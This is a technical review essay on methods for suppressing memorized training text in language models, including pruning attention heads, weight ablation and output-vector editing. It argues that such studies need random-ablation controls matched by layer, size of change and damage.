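BalancedSubnet offers the best compromise in the table. On the smaller model, it suppressed about as much memorized text as Hard Concrete or activation size, but raised perplexity by 5%, compared with 44% and 27% for those methods. On the larger model, perplexity rose by 17%, and the model still reproduced 33 of the 505 sequences word for word. That much remaining memorization may be acceptable for song lyrics, but probably not for medical records.

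The running times are shorter than they would be in practice, because they cover only the best run for each method. Sakarvadia and colleagues searched over eight removal fractions, three training lengths and three values of *w* for BalancedSubnet, or 72 combinations. If each had taken 233 seconds on the larger model, the search would have taken nearly five hours. Greedy had a single setting, so its running time is closer to the total time needed.

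On the Pythia models, BalancedSubnet and Subnet remove roughly 2–10% of all weights, while most of the other weight-based methods remove less than 0.01%. In the larger model, 2% is about 140 million weights, removed to suppress 505 passages of 40 tokens each. It seems unlikely that all of these weights store the passages. Many may be weights the model can do without, which the method can remove without hurting performance on the retained text. Removing the same number of weights at random would help to settle this, but Sakarvadia and colleagues report no such comparison.

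## What random ablation controls for, and how to match it

Sakarvadia and colleagues don't compare BalancedSubnet with random ablation, though the comparison is simple to run. A researcher restores the weights BalancedSubnet removed, removes the same number at random, and counts how many memorized passages the model still reproduces. If random removal suppresses as many passages, BalancedSubnet's result is no evidence of where the model stores them. If it suppresses fewer, the weights BalancedSubnet chose may store the passages, or the model may need those weights to write any text at all.

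In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turn this reasoning into a formal test for circuits, small subnetworks that researchers believe carry out a particular task. The test compares the chosen circuit with a reference distribution of results from many randomly drawn circuits. The null hypothesis might be that the chosen circuit beats a random one less than 90% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the chosen circuit if the null hypothesis is true.

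Shi and colleagues point out that the choice of reference distribution determines how hard the test is. Beating random components can be an easy test, because almost any circuit looks special next to random circuits that do nothing. The four circuits they took from published work on transformers were far from random subnetworks, but none met all three of their stricter criteria: matching the full model's performance, containing everything the model needs for the task, and having no unnecessary connections.

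### How many random draws

The simplest version of the test ranks a targeted edit among *n* random ablations. If *b* of them suppress at least as much memorized text as the edit does, the one-sided p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*)/(1 + *n*)

Five random ablations can't give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the edit beats every one of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random ablations, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. If the null hypothesis is instead that the edit beats random ablation less than 90% of the time, winning all n comparisons gives a p-value of 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five comparisons and first falls below 0.05 at 29.

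Using many test sequences doesn't make up for having few random draws, because it measures the effect of each draw precisely but not how much the draws differ. Suppose one attention head in 20 is essential for reciting memorized text. Five random single-head ablations would miss all such heads 77% of the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that no single head matters much. Reporting every draw, not just the average, makes any outliers visible. Each extra draw requires another round of text generation but no training, and researchers can reduce the computation by testing each draw on a sample of the sequences.

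### Why equal numbers are not enough

Some components matter far more than others, so ablating a random set of the same size as the targeted one can be a very weak control. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, although they did not study memorization. They looked for neurons that stay highly active on prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks, counting every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90 such "keystone neurons", or 0.007% of the total. Zeroing them reduced the model's scores on all four benchmarks to zero and raised its perplexity on web text from 12 to 522. Zeroing 90 random neurons lowered its MMLU score only from 71.3% to 70.6%.

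Suppose a localization method ranks neurons by their activation on a memorized phone number, and its selection happens to include the keystone neurons. Ablating that selection would suppress the number more than any of 99 random draws of the same size, giving a p-value of 0.01. But it would be wrong to conclude that these neurons carry the phone number, because the model could no longer answer anything.

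A better control matches the random components to the selected ones in number and in other properties, such as layer. Chang and colleagues found that ablation in the lowest layer damages memorized text indiscriminately, so a method that favours this layer would outperform random draws spread over the whole network. To remove this advantage, a researcher can replace each selected component with a random one from the same layer, as Hakimi and colleagues do in one of their random-neuron conditions.

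The effect of random ablation also depends on the type of module. Ji and colleagues ablated the same number of random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 fell from 74.8% to 62.8% when the neurons came from the attention keys, which help determine which tokens a head attends to. It rose slightly, to 76.4%, when they came from the matrices that feed the MLP neurons. None of these random ablations came close to causing the collapse that followed from ablating the keystone neurons, so module type alone doesn't explain that collapse.

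Neurons with large weights are a much tougher comparison than random ones. Ji and colleagues chose neurons in three ways and zeroed the same number each time. The table shows the results.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: MMLU | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 71.3% | 49.6% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
| Random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Neurons with large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 45.2% | 10.8% |
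| Keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the Qwen model, zeroing random neurons caused only 8% of the drop on MATH-500 that zeroing the keystone neurons did, whereas zeroing neurons with large weights caused 86% of it. Someone who ran only the random control would conclude that the method had found something unique to the keystone neurons, when zeroing neurons with large weights causes most of the same drop. A study of memorization also needs the large-weight control, because a score that depends on the size of a neuron's contribution will tend to be higher for neurons with large weights.

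Ji and colleagues also overwrote each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and module, and the model still collapsed. This rules out zeroing as the cause, because the overwritten neurons had ordinary, nonzero weights. The experiment doesn't test the choice of neurons, since both overwriting and zeroing remove the keystone neurons. To test that, a researcher would keep the keystone neurons and zero others from the same layer and module.

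### Matching the size of the change

Zeroing a barely active neuron changes almost nothing, so ablating random neurons, even from the same layers, may change the model much less than the targeted edit does. This probably explains why ablating random neurons barely affected perplexity in Chang and colleagues' DEL benchmark.

To match the size of the change, a researcher can add up the activation-size scores of the selected neurons, then pick random neurons until their total is equal. If 20 selected neurons total 60 units and random neurons average 0.5 units each, the random ablation should include about 120 neurons. For an edit that rewrites weights, the researcher can match the length of the weight change instead. Applying an equally long change to other neurons tests whether the choice of neurons mattered, while applying one in a random direction to the same neurons tests whether the direction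 mattered.

Matching can also be too close. If the scores come from the memorized text, random neurons that match the selected ones may be the ones the method would have picked next. The comparison would then show little difference even if the method worked well. Measuring contributions on ordinary text is safer.

### Matching the damage

None of these controls guarantees that the targeted edit and the random ablation damage the model's general ability equally. To match the damage, a researcher can increase the random ablation step by step and compare the two interventions where the damage is the same.

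Ji and colleagues ran such a sweep on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Random neurons zeroed | Perplexity on web text | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| 1,408 | 12.0 | 70.5% | 47.8% |
| 14,272 | 19.0 | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| 71,936 | 447 | 18.6% | 0% |
| 144,064 | 7,910 | 0% | 0% |

Zeroing the keystone neurons has a very different effect from zeroing an equal number of random ones, but the difference is much smaller when the random set is large enough to produce roughly the same perplexity. Zeroing 71,936 random neurons raised perplexity to 447, compared with 522 for the 90 keystone neurons, and left the model with an MMLU score below the 25% it could get by guessing. The keystone neurons are therefore unusual mainly because zeroing so few of them does so much damage. Likewise, a small set of neurons that suppresses memorized text may offer no better trade-off between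 suppression and damage than a larger random set.

Perplexity alone is not always a good measure of damage. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 keystone neurons raised web-text perplexity only from 15.7 to 19.5, but scores on all four benchmarks fell to zero. Two arms matched on perplexity could therefore include a working model and one that can't answer any questions. A careful match would use at least one task that requires the model to generate an answer, and text that was not used to choose the components in either arm.

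### What to put in place of an activation

Zeroing is only one way to disable a component. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama disabled randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads and varied only the replacement value. With half of these neurons disabled, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to:

- 51% when each neuron took its most common value
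- 50% when it took its average
- 48% when it was zero
- 18–27% when it took values recorded on random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, which is called resampling

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablating a neuron does damage in two ways: the model loses the information the neuron carried, and later layers receive unusual values that act as noise. This is a reason to use the same kind of replacement in the targeted and random arms, but the amount of noise may still differ between them. Zero is a normal value for most of the neurons they examined, but a minority are rarely near it. A method that selects highly active neurons will probably pick more of that minority than chance would, so zeroing adds more noise to the targeted arm. Replacing each neuron's value with its average instead should reduce this bias.

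Resampling does less collateral damage if the replacement comes from a similar prompt. For a task about dates, Shi and colleagues describe changing only the year in a sentence and recording the activations on the changed sentence. For Marta's phone number, the replacement values could come from "Ring Petra Lund on". The neurons would then keep their usual response to "Ring" and a name, and lose only the part that depends on Marta's name.

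The choice of intervention can determine whether a good ranking of neurons beats a random one. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as gender and tense, then compared these rankings with random ones and with the same rankings reversed. Zeroing neurons showed little difference between them. Usually, 200 to 400 neurons could be zeroed without affecting the output, and in some settings the reversed ranking did better than the original.

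They then shifted the neurons towards their typical values for a different attribute, such as feminine instead of masculine, and their rankings consistently beat the random ones. For example, shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender produced the right word with the wrong gender 37% of the time, whereas zeroing 50 neurons never did. If zeroing random components suppresses memorized text just as well as zeroing the selected ones, the experiment doesn't support the selection, but a finer intervention might still reveal a difference.

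### Pruning attention heads

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro look for attention heads that a model can do without, remove them, and count how many memorized sequences the model still reproduces. They match their random control only by the number of heads removed.

To find these heads, they give each one a gate that is either open or closed, and freeze the model's weights. Training adjusts a number α for each head, and the gate is open if σ(α) is above 0.5. The objective is to minimize

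max(0, L_gated − L_original − log *r*) + λ Σ σ(α)

where the losses L are on ordinary text, either from Wikipedia (the WikiText-103 benchmark) or from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The constant *r* is the permitted ratio between the pruned model's perplexity and the original's. With *r* set to 1, the first term penalizes any rise in loss, while the second rewards closing more gates. Memorized text doesn't appear anywhere in the objective.

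For GPT-2-XL, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro collected OpenWebText sequences that the model reproduces exactly. For two Pythia models, they sampled 20,000 sequences from a public list of memorized text. Their random ablation removes the same number of heads as the gates do, and they average its results over five draws. This table shows how many sequences remained *k*-extractable in the comparison using gates trained on WikiText.

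| | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity | *k* = 16 | *k* = 32 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, unmodified | 0 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| GPT-2-XL, gates | 729 | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| GPT-2-XL, random | 729 | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |
| Pythia-2.8B, unmodified | 0 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B, gates | 396 | 7.32 | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
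| Pythia-2.8B, random | 396 | 18.30 | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 |
| Pythia-6.9B, unmodified | 0 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gates | 374 | 6.73 | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 |
| Pythia-6.9B, random | 374 | 17.20 | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 |

In GPT-2-XL, random pruning suppressed more memorized text than the gates at all three lengths, but it did so by breaking the model. The pruned model's perplexity was 147, which means its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 147 equally likely tokens at every step. Such a model can hardly reproduce 32 tokens in a row, even if the heads that carry the text remain. The gates are clearly a better mitigation than removing 729 heads at random, because they cut 32-extractable sequences by 91% and improved perplexity.

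Randomly removing 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads is almost certain to remove some that the model needs. Even if only five heads were indispensable, a random draw would keep all five less than 1% of the time. On average, a random draw includes about 443 of the 729 heads that the gates remove, so the difference in perplexity comes from replacing the other 286 with heads that the gates keep.

On the Pythia models, the gates left about a third fewer 32-extractable sequences than random pruning in the smaller model and a quarter fewer in the larger one. At *k* = 50 the two arms were nearly equal. They were also close when the gates used LAMBADA and removed fewer heads:

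| | Heads removed | LAMBADA accuracy: unmodified | Gates | Random | 32-extractable: gates | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 558 | 61.3% | 61.5% | 20.1% | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 249 | 74.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% | 6,995 | 7,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 244 | 78.1% | 77.6% | 41.0% | 7,222 | 7,503 |

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that which heads are removed matters as much as how many. This is true of the model's ability to write, but judging by their figures, the number seems to matter much more for memorization. In the two Pythia rows, the gates left only 4–5% fewer memorized sequences than random pruning did. They don't report the spread between random draws, and five draws are too few to establish such a small difference anyway.

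The study therefore supports choosing heads by utility, meaning how little ordinary text depends on them. It doesn't localize memorization. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that the WikiText and LAMBADA gates remove different heads but both suppress memorized text, and they infer that memorization is spread across the attention layers.

### Gaps in the head-pruning evidence

The study has no random arm with the same perplexity as the gates. Random pruning is unlikely to match the gates' 9.16, because it would have to improve the model. But Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro could set *r* to 1.5, which would let the gates raise GPT-2-XL's perplexity to about 15. They could then remove random heads until the random arm reached the same perplexity. That arm would lose far fewer heads and probably reproduce much more memorized text, which would strengthen the case for gates as a mitigation. To test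 localization, they could train several different sets of gates that preserve ordinary text equally well, then check whether gates that also target memorized text do better.

Another problem is that the tables report performance only on a held-out portion of the benchmark used to train the gates, while the memorized sequences come from other sources. GPT-2's developers left Wikipedia out of its training data, so gates trained on WikiText may partly adapt the model to Wikipedia at the expense of other web text. This would explain why removing 61% of the heads improved perplexity, and some of the lost recitation could then be ordinary damage that WikiText doesn't measure. Measuring perplexity on fresh OpenWebText passages would show whether this happened.

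One row of the random results for GPT-2-XL is probably a copying error. Both of the study's tables give 140, 330 and 910, even though one describes the removal of 729 heads and the other 558, and averages over separate random draws are very unlikely to agree exactly at all three lengths. The comparison of 330 sequences with 473 may therefore be wrong, although the perplexity of 146.82 would still show that random pruning broke the model.

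The Pythia baseline is also suspicious because it is exactly 20,000 at every length, which may be the number of sequences tested rather than the number the unmodified model reproduced. A 32-extractable sequence is not necessarily 16- or 50-extractable, and the re-test by Eichin and colleagues suggests that some sequences on such public lists fail even at 32 tokens. At *k* = 32, correcting for the 10–20% shortfall in that re-test would reduce the gates' effect in Pythia-2.8B only slightly, from 86% to 82–84%. The correct baselines at 16 and 50 tokens are harder to guess.

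Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also propose a mechanism. In the unmodified models, a head more often puts over 95% of its attention on a single earlier position when the text is memorized, and different heads more often agree on that position. In GPT-2-XL, pruning reduced this concentration by 73% on memorized text and by 64% on other text. It also reduced the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorized text, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text.

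This suggests that the gates mainly weaken unusually confident predictions. But Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report these measurements only for the unmodified and gated models, and removing random heads might have a similar effect. They also acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

### Removing a few thousand weights

Eichin and colleagues tested a far smaller intervention. Their calculation of how training on a sequence affects the loss on that sequence also scores each weight by how much it contributed to lowering the loss. They added up these scores over 64 memorized sequences, set the top-ranked weights to zero, and checked how many sequences remained 32-extractable.

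In Pythia-1B, zeroing about 0.002% of the weights was enough to remove 32-extractability from the sample. That is roughly 16,000 of the 800 million weights outside the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. BalancedSubnet removed a share about a thousand times larger from the larger Pythia models, but it had more sequences to suppress. Scores from as early as step 2,000 of training also worked, but required about ten times as many weights. Replacing weights with their group's average instead of zero gave comparable results, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on zeroing.

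To check for damage, Eichin and colleagues measured the model's loss on control sequences it had not memorized. Only the largest ablations broke the model, and the smaller ones raised this loss by less than 0.1, which increases perplexity by at most 11%. The check is more convincing because one version of the method failed it. When the researchers let the method select embedding weights, the model's performance on the control sequences broke down along with its memorization, and they rejected that version.

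The low control loss rules out the explanation that applied to random pruning in GPT-2-XL, which was that the model could no longer write, but it doesn't show that these particular weights were necessary. Because exact matching is so strict, a slight disturbance can change the count a lot. If an ablation left the model with a 90% chance of choosing each correct token, and errors were independent, only about 3% of sequences would still match exactly. Zeroing other weights might cause a similar disturbance without raising the average loss on control text much.

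A random-ablation arm would help measure how fragile the sequences are. In their appendix, Eichin and colleagues mention a baseline of random masks with the same number of weights, but they give no result for it in the text or figure captions. This baseline would be easy to beat anyway, since ablating 16,000 weights scattered over the whole network probably does very little. A harder baseline would draw random weights of similar size from the same matrices as the targeted weights, most of which are in the attention layers.

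Better still, Eichin and colleagues could score weights by their influence on the control sequences and zero the top 0.00002 of the weights. If this suppressed the memorized sequences just as well, the weights they originally selected would be ones that matter to text in general. They could also test the original ablation on memorized sequences not used for scoring, to see whether the weights are specific to the 64 sequences or support recitation more widely.

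The researchers zeroed every attention head, one at a time, in the three attention layers where the memorized sequences' training updates agreed most, which is more thorough than drawing heads at random. Most heads had little effect. But zeroing head 0 in the first layer left only 5 recited sequences and 1 recollected sequence extractable, and raised loss on the control sequences by about 0.25, equivalent to a 28% rise in perplexity.

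The comparison covers every head in those layers, so it shows how unusual this one is without relying on a random sample. The effect appeared only in models with up to 1 billion parameters. In models with 1.4 billion or more, the same search found no single head whose ablation removed memorization.

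## Neuron edits tested against matched controls

Hakimi and colleagues ran a fuller set of controls than the pruning studies. Their method, Output Vector Editing (OVE), rewrites what a few MLP neurons contribute to the model's output. They compared it with zeroing the same neurons and with making the same kind of edit to random ones. These comparisons help separate the effect of the edit from the effect of choosing the right neurons.

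### How the edit works

OVE selects MLP layers, then neurons within them, and leaves the neurons' activations alone. As before, neuron *i* adds aᵢ**v**ᵢ to the residual stream. The model converts the stream into token scores with an unembedding matrix W, which has one column **u**ₜ for each token *t*. Leaving aside later layers and normalization, the neuron therefore adds

aᵢ (**u**ₜ · **v**ᵢ)

to the score of token *t*. OVE changes **v**ᵢ to reverse this contribution. The strength β, which Hakimi and colleagues set to 20, determines how large a reversal OVE requests. If neuron B in the toy network adds 2 to the score of "555", OVE requests −40.

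OVE also requests that the neuron's effect on every other token stay the same. An output vector generally can't satisfy both requests, because OLMo-7B has 50,280 tokens in its vocabulary and only 4,096 numbers in each output vector. OVE therefore uses the least-squares solution, which is the change in **v**ᵢ that minimizes the squared error over the whole vocabulary:

Δ**v**ᵢ = δᵢ (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ **u**ₜ

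Here δᵢ is the requested change in **u**ₜ · **v**ᵢ. Taking the dot product with **u**ₜ gives the change that the edit achieves:

**u**ₜ · Δ**v**ᵢ = cₜ δᵢ, where cₜ = **u**ₜᵀ (W Wᵀ)⁻¹ **u**ₜ

The realized fraction cₜ lies between 0 and 1. It depends only on the token and the unembedding matrix, so it is the same for every neuron.

If a neuron promotes the token, reversing its contribution to −β times the original requires a change of −(1 + β) times the original. Only the fraction cₜ of this change happens, so the neuron ends up contributing

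[1 − cₜ(1 + β)] × aᵢ (**u**ₜ · **v**ᵢ)

This is negative only if cₜ exceeds 1/(1 + β). At strength 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table shows what happens to neuron B at different values of cₜ, ignoring side effects on other tokens.

| Realized fraction | Neuron B adds to "555" | Probability of "555" after Marta's name |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2 | 67% |
| 3% | 0.74 | 36% |
| 4.8% (1/21) | 0 | 21% |
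| 8% | −1.36 | 6% |
| 20% | −6.40 | under 0.1% |

At 3%, greedy decoding already produces "0800" instead of "555", but sampling still leaks the start of the number more than a third of the time. At 1/21, the edit has the same effect on "555" as zeroing the neuron.

The values of cₜ across the vocabulary add up to the length of the output vector, so their average in OLMo-7B is 4,096/50,280, or 8.1%. Rare tokens tend to have lower values. On a development set of memorized passages, Hakimi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.84 between a token's rarity and its realized fraction.

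The algebra also shows how much the edit affects other tokens. The target token accounts for a fraction cₜ of the sum of the squared changes in all token scores. When cₜ is 8%, the other 92% falls on the remaining 50,279 tokens. For neuron B, this is a typical change of about 0.05 per token, although the changes need not be equal.

Edits seem to fail more often when the realized fraction is low. When OVE edited each passage at a single position, all 28 passages with a median realized fraction below 5% remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages at 20% or above. The passages also differ in their tokens and selected neurons, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of cₜ.

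### Editing at several positions

The single-position version of OVE depends heavily on which token is at that position. It found nothing to edit in 49 of the 634 OLMo-7B passages and left 63.56% of all passages recoverable. But a 20-token continuation usually has several places where an edit could interrupt the copying.

The multi-anchor version, OVE-MA, searches for these places. It scores positions in the continuation by expected suppression relative to the weight change required, then divides a fixed number of updates among the highest-scoring positions. Each update changes one neuron's output vector. In the main experiment, OVE-MA made at most five updates per passage and was able to edit all 634 passages.

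The easiest token to suppress may not be the sensitive one. In Marta's line, OVE-MA might interrupt the copying only at the word "after", when the model has already output the phone number. This matters less for a paragraph of prose, where any early departure from the text limits the copying.

Hakimi and colleagues also compared rules for choosing a single position to edit, again with at most five updates. Editing at the rarest token achieved 9% of the requested change on average and did little damage, but suppressed memorized text poorly. Editing at the position where the largest share of the requested change was achieved raised that figure to 23%, but made 10.7% of the model's correct predictions wrong in other contexts where the same tokens were correct. Common tokens are easier to suppress, but they are also more often the correct prediction elsewhere.

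### Results on 634 passages

The passages come from books and web pages in OLMo-7B's training data, and the unedited model reproduces all of them under greedy decoding. Hakimi and colleagues edited the model for one passage at a time, restoring the original weights before each new edit. After each edit, they generated 21 continuations from the same prefix, using greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step, so it can find a probable passage even when its first token is not the most probable one. The researchers counted a passage as recovered if any of the 21 outputs had a high enough BLEU score against the original.

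| | Passages recovered | Correct predictions lost in other contexts needing the same tokens | Change in perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 24.45% | 19.31% | +0.12% |
| Same selected neurons, zeroed | 71.92% | 4.65% | +0.33% |
| Random neurons in the same layers, same edit | 100% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Activation steering | 28.39% | 7.80% | +6.0% |
| REVS | 32.02% | 4.06% | +0.20% |
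| OVE, single position | 63.56% | 7.11% | +0.10% |
| OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 2.05% | 53.34% | +0.51% |

Zeroing uses the same neurons as OVE-MA and changes only the intervention. It left 456 passages recoverable, compared with 155 for OVE-MA, so most of the suppression depends on how OVE changes the neurons. One reason is that zeroing can remove a neuron's contribution to a token's score but can't make that contribution negative. If a selected neuron already lowers the token's score, OVE strengthens that effect, while zeroing removes it and may make the memorized token more likely.

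This comparison doesn't show whether OVE's advantage comes from editing only one token's score or from changing that score so much. A researcher could test this by choosing β for each token so that the neuron's contribution to that token becomes zero. The edit would then remove as much support for the token as ablation does, while mostly preserving the neuron's effect on other tokens.

### The random edit

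A control applied the same edit to random neurons in the selected layers to test whether the choice of neurons mattered. This suppressed none of the 634 passages, so neither the choice of layers nor the number of updates can explain OVE-MA's success.

However, the random edits were probably far smaller. OVE's target change is proportional to the neuron's existing effect on the token, and the actual change also depends on the neuron's activation. Suppose a selected neuron adds 2 to the token's score and a random one adds 0.002. At a realized fraction of 20%, the edit lowers the score by 8.4 through the selected neuron and by 0.0084 through the random one. After the random edits, the model kept almost all of its correct predictions and its perplexity was unchanged, as expected if the edits hardly changed it.

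A control matched on the size of the change would need a larger β for the random neurons. If editing the random neurons then suppressed the passage just as well with no more damage, localization would have little practical value beyond finding neurons that need a smaller β.

This arm is also a random edit rather than a random ablation, so it doesn't show whether larger-scale random ablation would work as a remedy. The same applies to the REVS comparison, in which Ashuach and colleagues found that REVS worked better with the neurons it selects than with randomly selected ones.

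### Steering and REVS as competitors

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations while the model runs, without changing any weights. In *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025) used vectors from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into interpretable features. They picked features at random, varied the layer and steering strength, and asked a Gemma model for the opening lines of 40 well-known books. They report that steering suppressed memorized text with minimal loss of performance.

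Hakimi and colleagues steered OLMo-7B along the difference between two average activations. This left 180 passages recoverable, only 25 more than OVE-MA, so a broad push to the activations can suppress almost as many passages as a targeted edit. If we treat the two arms as independent samples, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, too small to rank them with confidence. The result doesn't directly test the method of Suri and colleagues, who steered differently.

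The two methods do different kinds of damage. Steering disrupted fewer than half as many same-token predictions as OVE-MA, but it raised perplexity on ordinary text by 6.0%, compared with 0.12% for OVE-MA. Steering also lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending, and by 1.5 points on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Which method appears less damaging therefore depends on whether a study measures perplexity or same-token predictions.

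REVS also rewrites output vectors, but it differs from OVE-MA in which tokens and neurons it chooses and how far it pushes them, and it makes about 75 times as many updates. The experiment therefore compares two complete methods and doesn't isolate the effect of any one difference.

REVS left 203 passages recoverable, 48 more than OVE-MA, but disrupted about a fifth as many same-token predictions. It also did better than the single-position version of OVE on both measures. At equal same-token damage, REVS would probably suppress more text than OVE on this model. However, every method was tested on the same contexts. REVS normally targets a passage's rarest tokens, so testing on contexts that need the passage's other tokens may understate the damage REVS does.

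### Recovery under other decoding methods

Greedy decoding makes both methods look better than they are, and also reverses their order:

| | Recovered with greedy decoding | Recovered in any of 21 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| OVE, single position | 41.01% | 63.56% |
| OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 14.51% | 24.45% |
| REVS | 12.62% | 32.02% |

Under greedy decoding alone, REVS appears slightly better than OVE-MA, suppressing 554 passages compared with 542. But 123 of the passages REVS suppressed (22%) reappeared in at least one of the other outputs, compared with 63 (12%) for OVE-MA. A slight change in probabilities can stop greedy decoding from producing a passage without stopping sampling or beam search, as with the swap of "six" and "five" in Marta's line.

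In one example, using lines from *Paradise Lost*, Hakimi and colleagues raised the score of the token that ends the output instead of lowering the memorized token's score. Greedy decoding then stopped immediately, so the passage appeared fully suppressed, but beam search with five candidates recovered all 20 of its tokens.

The multi-anchor version of this edit left only 18.14% of passages recoverable, fewer than ordinary OVE-MA. But in 90% of cases the greedy output ended within 20 tokens, so the model often avoided copying by stopping early. Raising the score of the next most likely token left 28.08% recoverable and made 9% of outputs degenerate into repetition. Raising the score of a string of asterisks hardly worked, with 99.37% still recoverable. Because low recovery doesn't guarantee a usable replacement, a good test should also record whether the model continues with sensible text.

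Testing 21 outputs gives a lower bound on the number of passages the model can still reproduce, since sampling more could reveal others. All 21 start from the same prefix, so they don't test whether a different prompt would bring a passage back. A separate test is needed to check whether further training would do so.

### Damage to text that needs the same tokens

A single OVE-MA edit made 19.31% of previously correct same-token predictions wrong, but almost none of this damage showed up on the broad benchmarks. On average, accuracy fell by 0.17 points on HellaSwag and 0.34 on ARC-Challenge, and rose by 0.02 on a test of factual questions. REVS changed each of these scores by no more than 0.2 points.

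To measure this damage, Hakimi and colleagues collected other sentences in which the correct next token was one the model must also predict to reproduce the memorized passage. They excluded any sentence that shared six consecutive tokens with the passage and kept only cases that the unedited model predicted correctly. This left 35,065 test cases for 632 of the passages, about 55 per passage. The damage figure is the share of these predictions that the edit made wrong, averaged over passages.

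An edit can break a fact that has nothing to do with the memorized passage it targets. In one severe case, the text named several law firms and stopped at "Mishcon". The unedited model gave "de", as in Mishcon de Reya, a probability of 93%. After the edit, the probability was effectively zero. Hakimi and colleagues chose this case for the size of the drop, so it isn't typical.

OVE's design helps explain such errors. The edit permanently changes a neuron's output vector, so the neuron now suppresses the target token in every context where it used to promote it. If neuron B were also active in a sentence about a film with a $555 million budget, it would push the model away from the correct number there too.

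Allowing more updates makes the trade-off much worse. With up to 20 updates per passage, OVE-MA left only 13 of the 634 passages recoverable, but made 53.34% of same-token predictions wrong. Perplexity on WikiText rose by just 0.51%, so checking perplexity alone would miss this damage.

### Damage near the forget set

Damage also concentrates around deleted examples when researchers change all of a model's weights. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) studied machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. The study used image classifiers small enough to retrain without the deleted images. Comparison with the retrained model separates the changes that deletion should cause from collateral damage.

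One experiment deleted half the training images of couches from CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and tested several unlearning methods. One of them, influence unlearning, estimates how the deleted images affected the weights and reverses that effect. Its overall test accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 72.1% for the retrained model, but its accuracy on new images of couches was 32.0%, compared with 49.6% after retraining. Because couches are only one class in 100, that 17.6-point gap lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

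For gradient ascent and for training on random labels, the gap from the retrained model widened as examples became more similar to the deleted ones. Dolgova and Stich derive this pattern for a simple case, linear regression with one deleted example. Let **x**_f be the deleted example's features and **x**_q those of an example that the model should still handle. After gradient ascent, the extra squared error on the second example is approximately proportional to

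(**x**_q · **x**_f)²

Each step of gradient ascent moves the weights along the deleted example's vector, **x**_f, so it changes predictions only for examples whose vectors have a component in that direction. For vectors of equal length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to **x**_f has 16 times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.2.

Language models differ greatly from linear regression, and Dolgova and Stich didn't test neuron edits. But the results for REVS show a similar contrast between nearby and unrelated knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues made Llama-3-8B unlearn 50 memorized web addresses with each of seven methods. Afterwards, the model reproduced between 7% and 51% of the other memorized web addresses, depending on the method, and 31% after REVS. Its MMLU score was between 62.0 and 62.3 after every method, compared with 62.2 before unlearning.

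The damage also varied with the type of text. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B to memorize a synthetic set of social security numbers, and REVS suppressed the targeted numbers almost completely while preserving 82% of the others. They tuned REVS on the social security numbers and email addresses but reused the email settings for web addresses, which may explain part of the difference. Good results with tuned settings on synthetic data may therefore be a poor guide to results on naturally memorized text of another kind.

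A test set should include text at several distances from the memorized passage. For Marta's phone number, it might contain:

- other phone numbers that the model should still know
- prompts of the same form, such as "Ring Petra Lund on"
- sentences on other subjects that need the token "555"
- ordinary web text and a general benchmark

Researchers should report the groups separately, because an average dominated by unrelated text will hide damage to the other groups. They should also keep the test cases out of any retained text used to guide the edit. Dolgova and Stich, who analyze unlearning with random labels, show that fine-tuning on the retained examples can restore the model's predictions on those examples without restoring them on new examples nearby.

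### Accumulated edits

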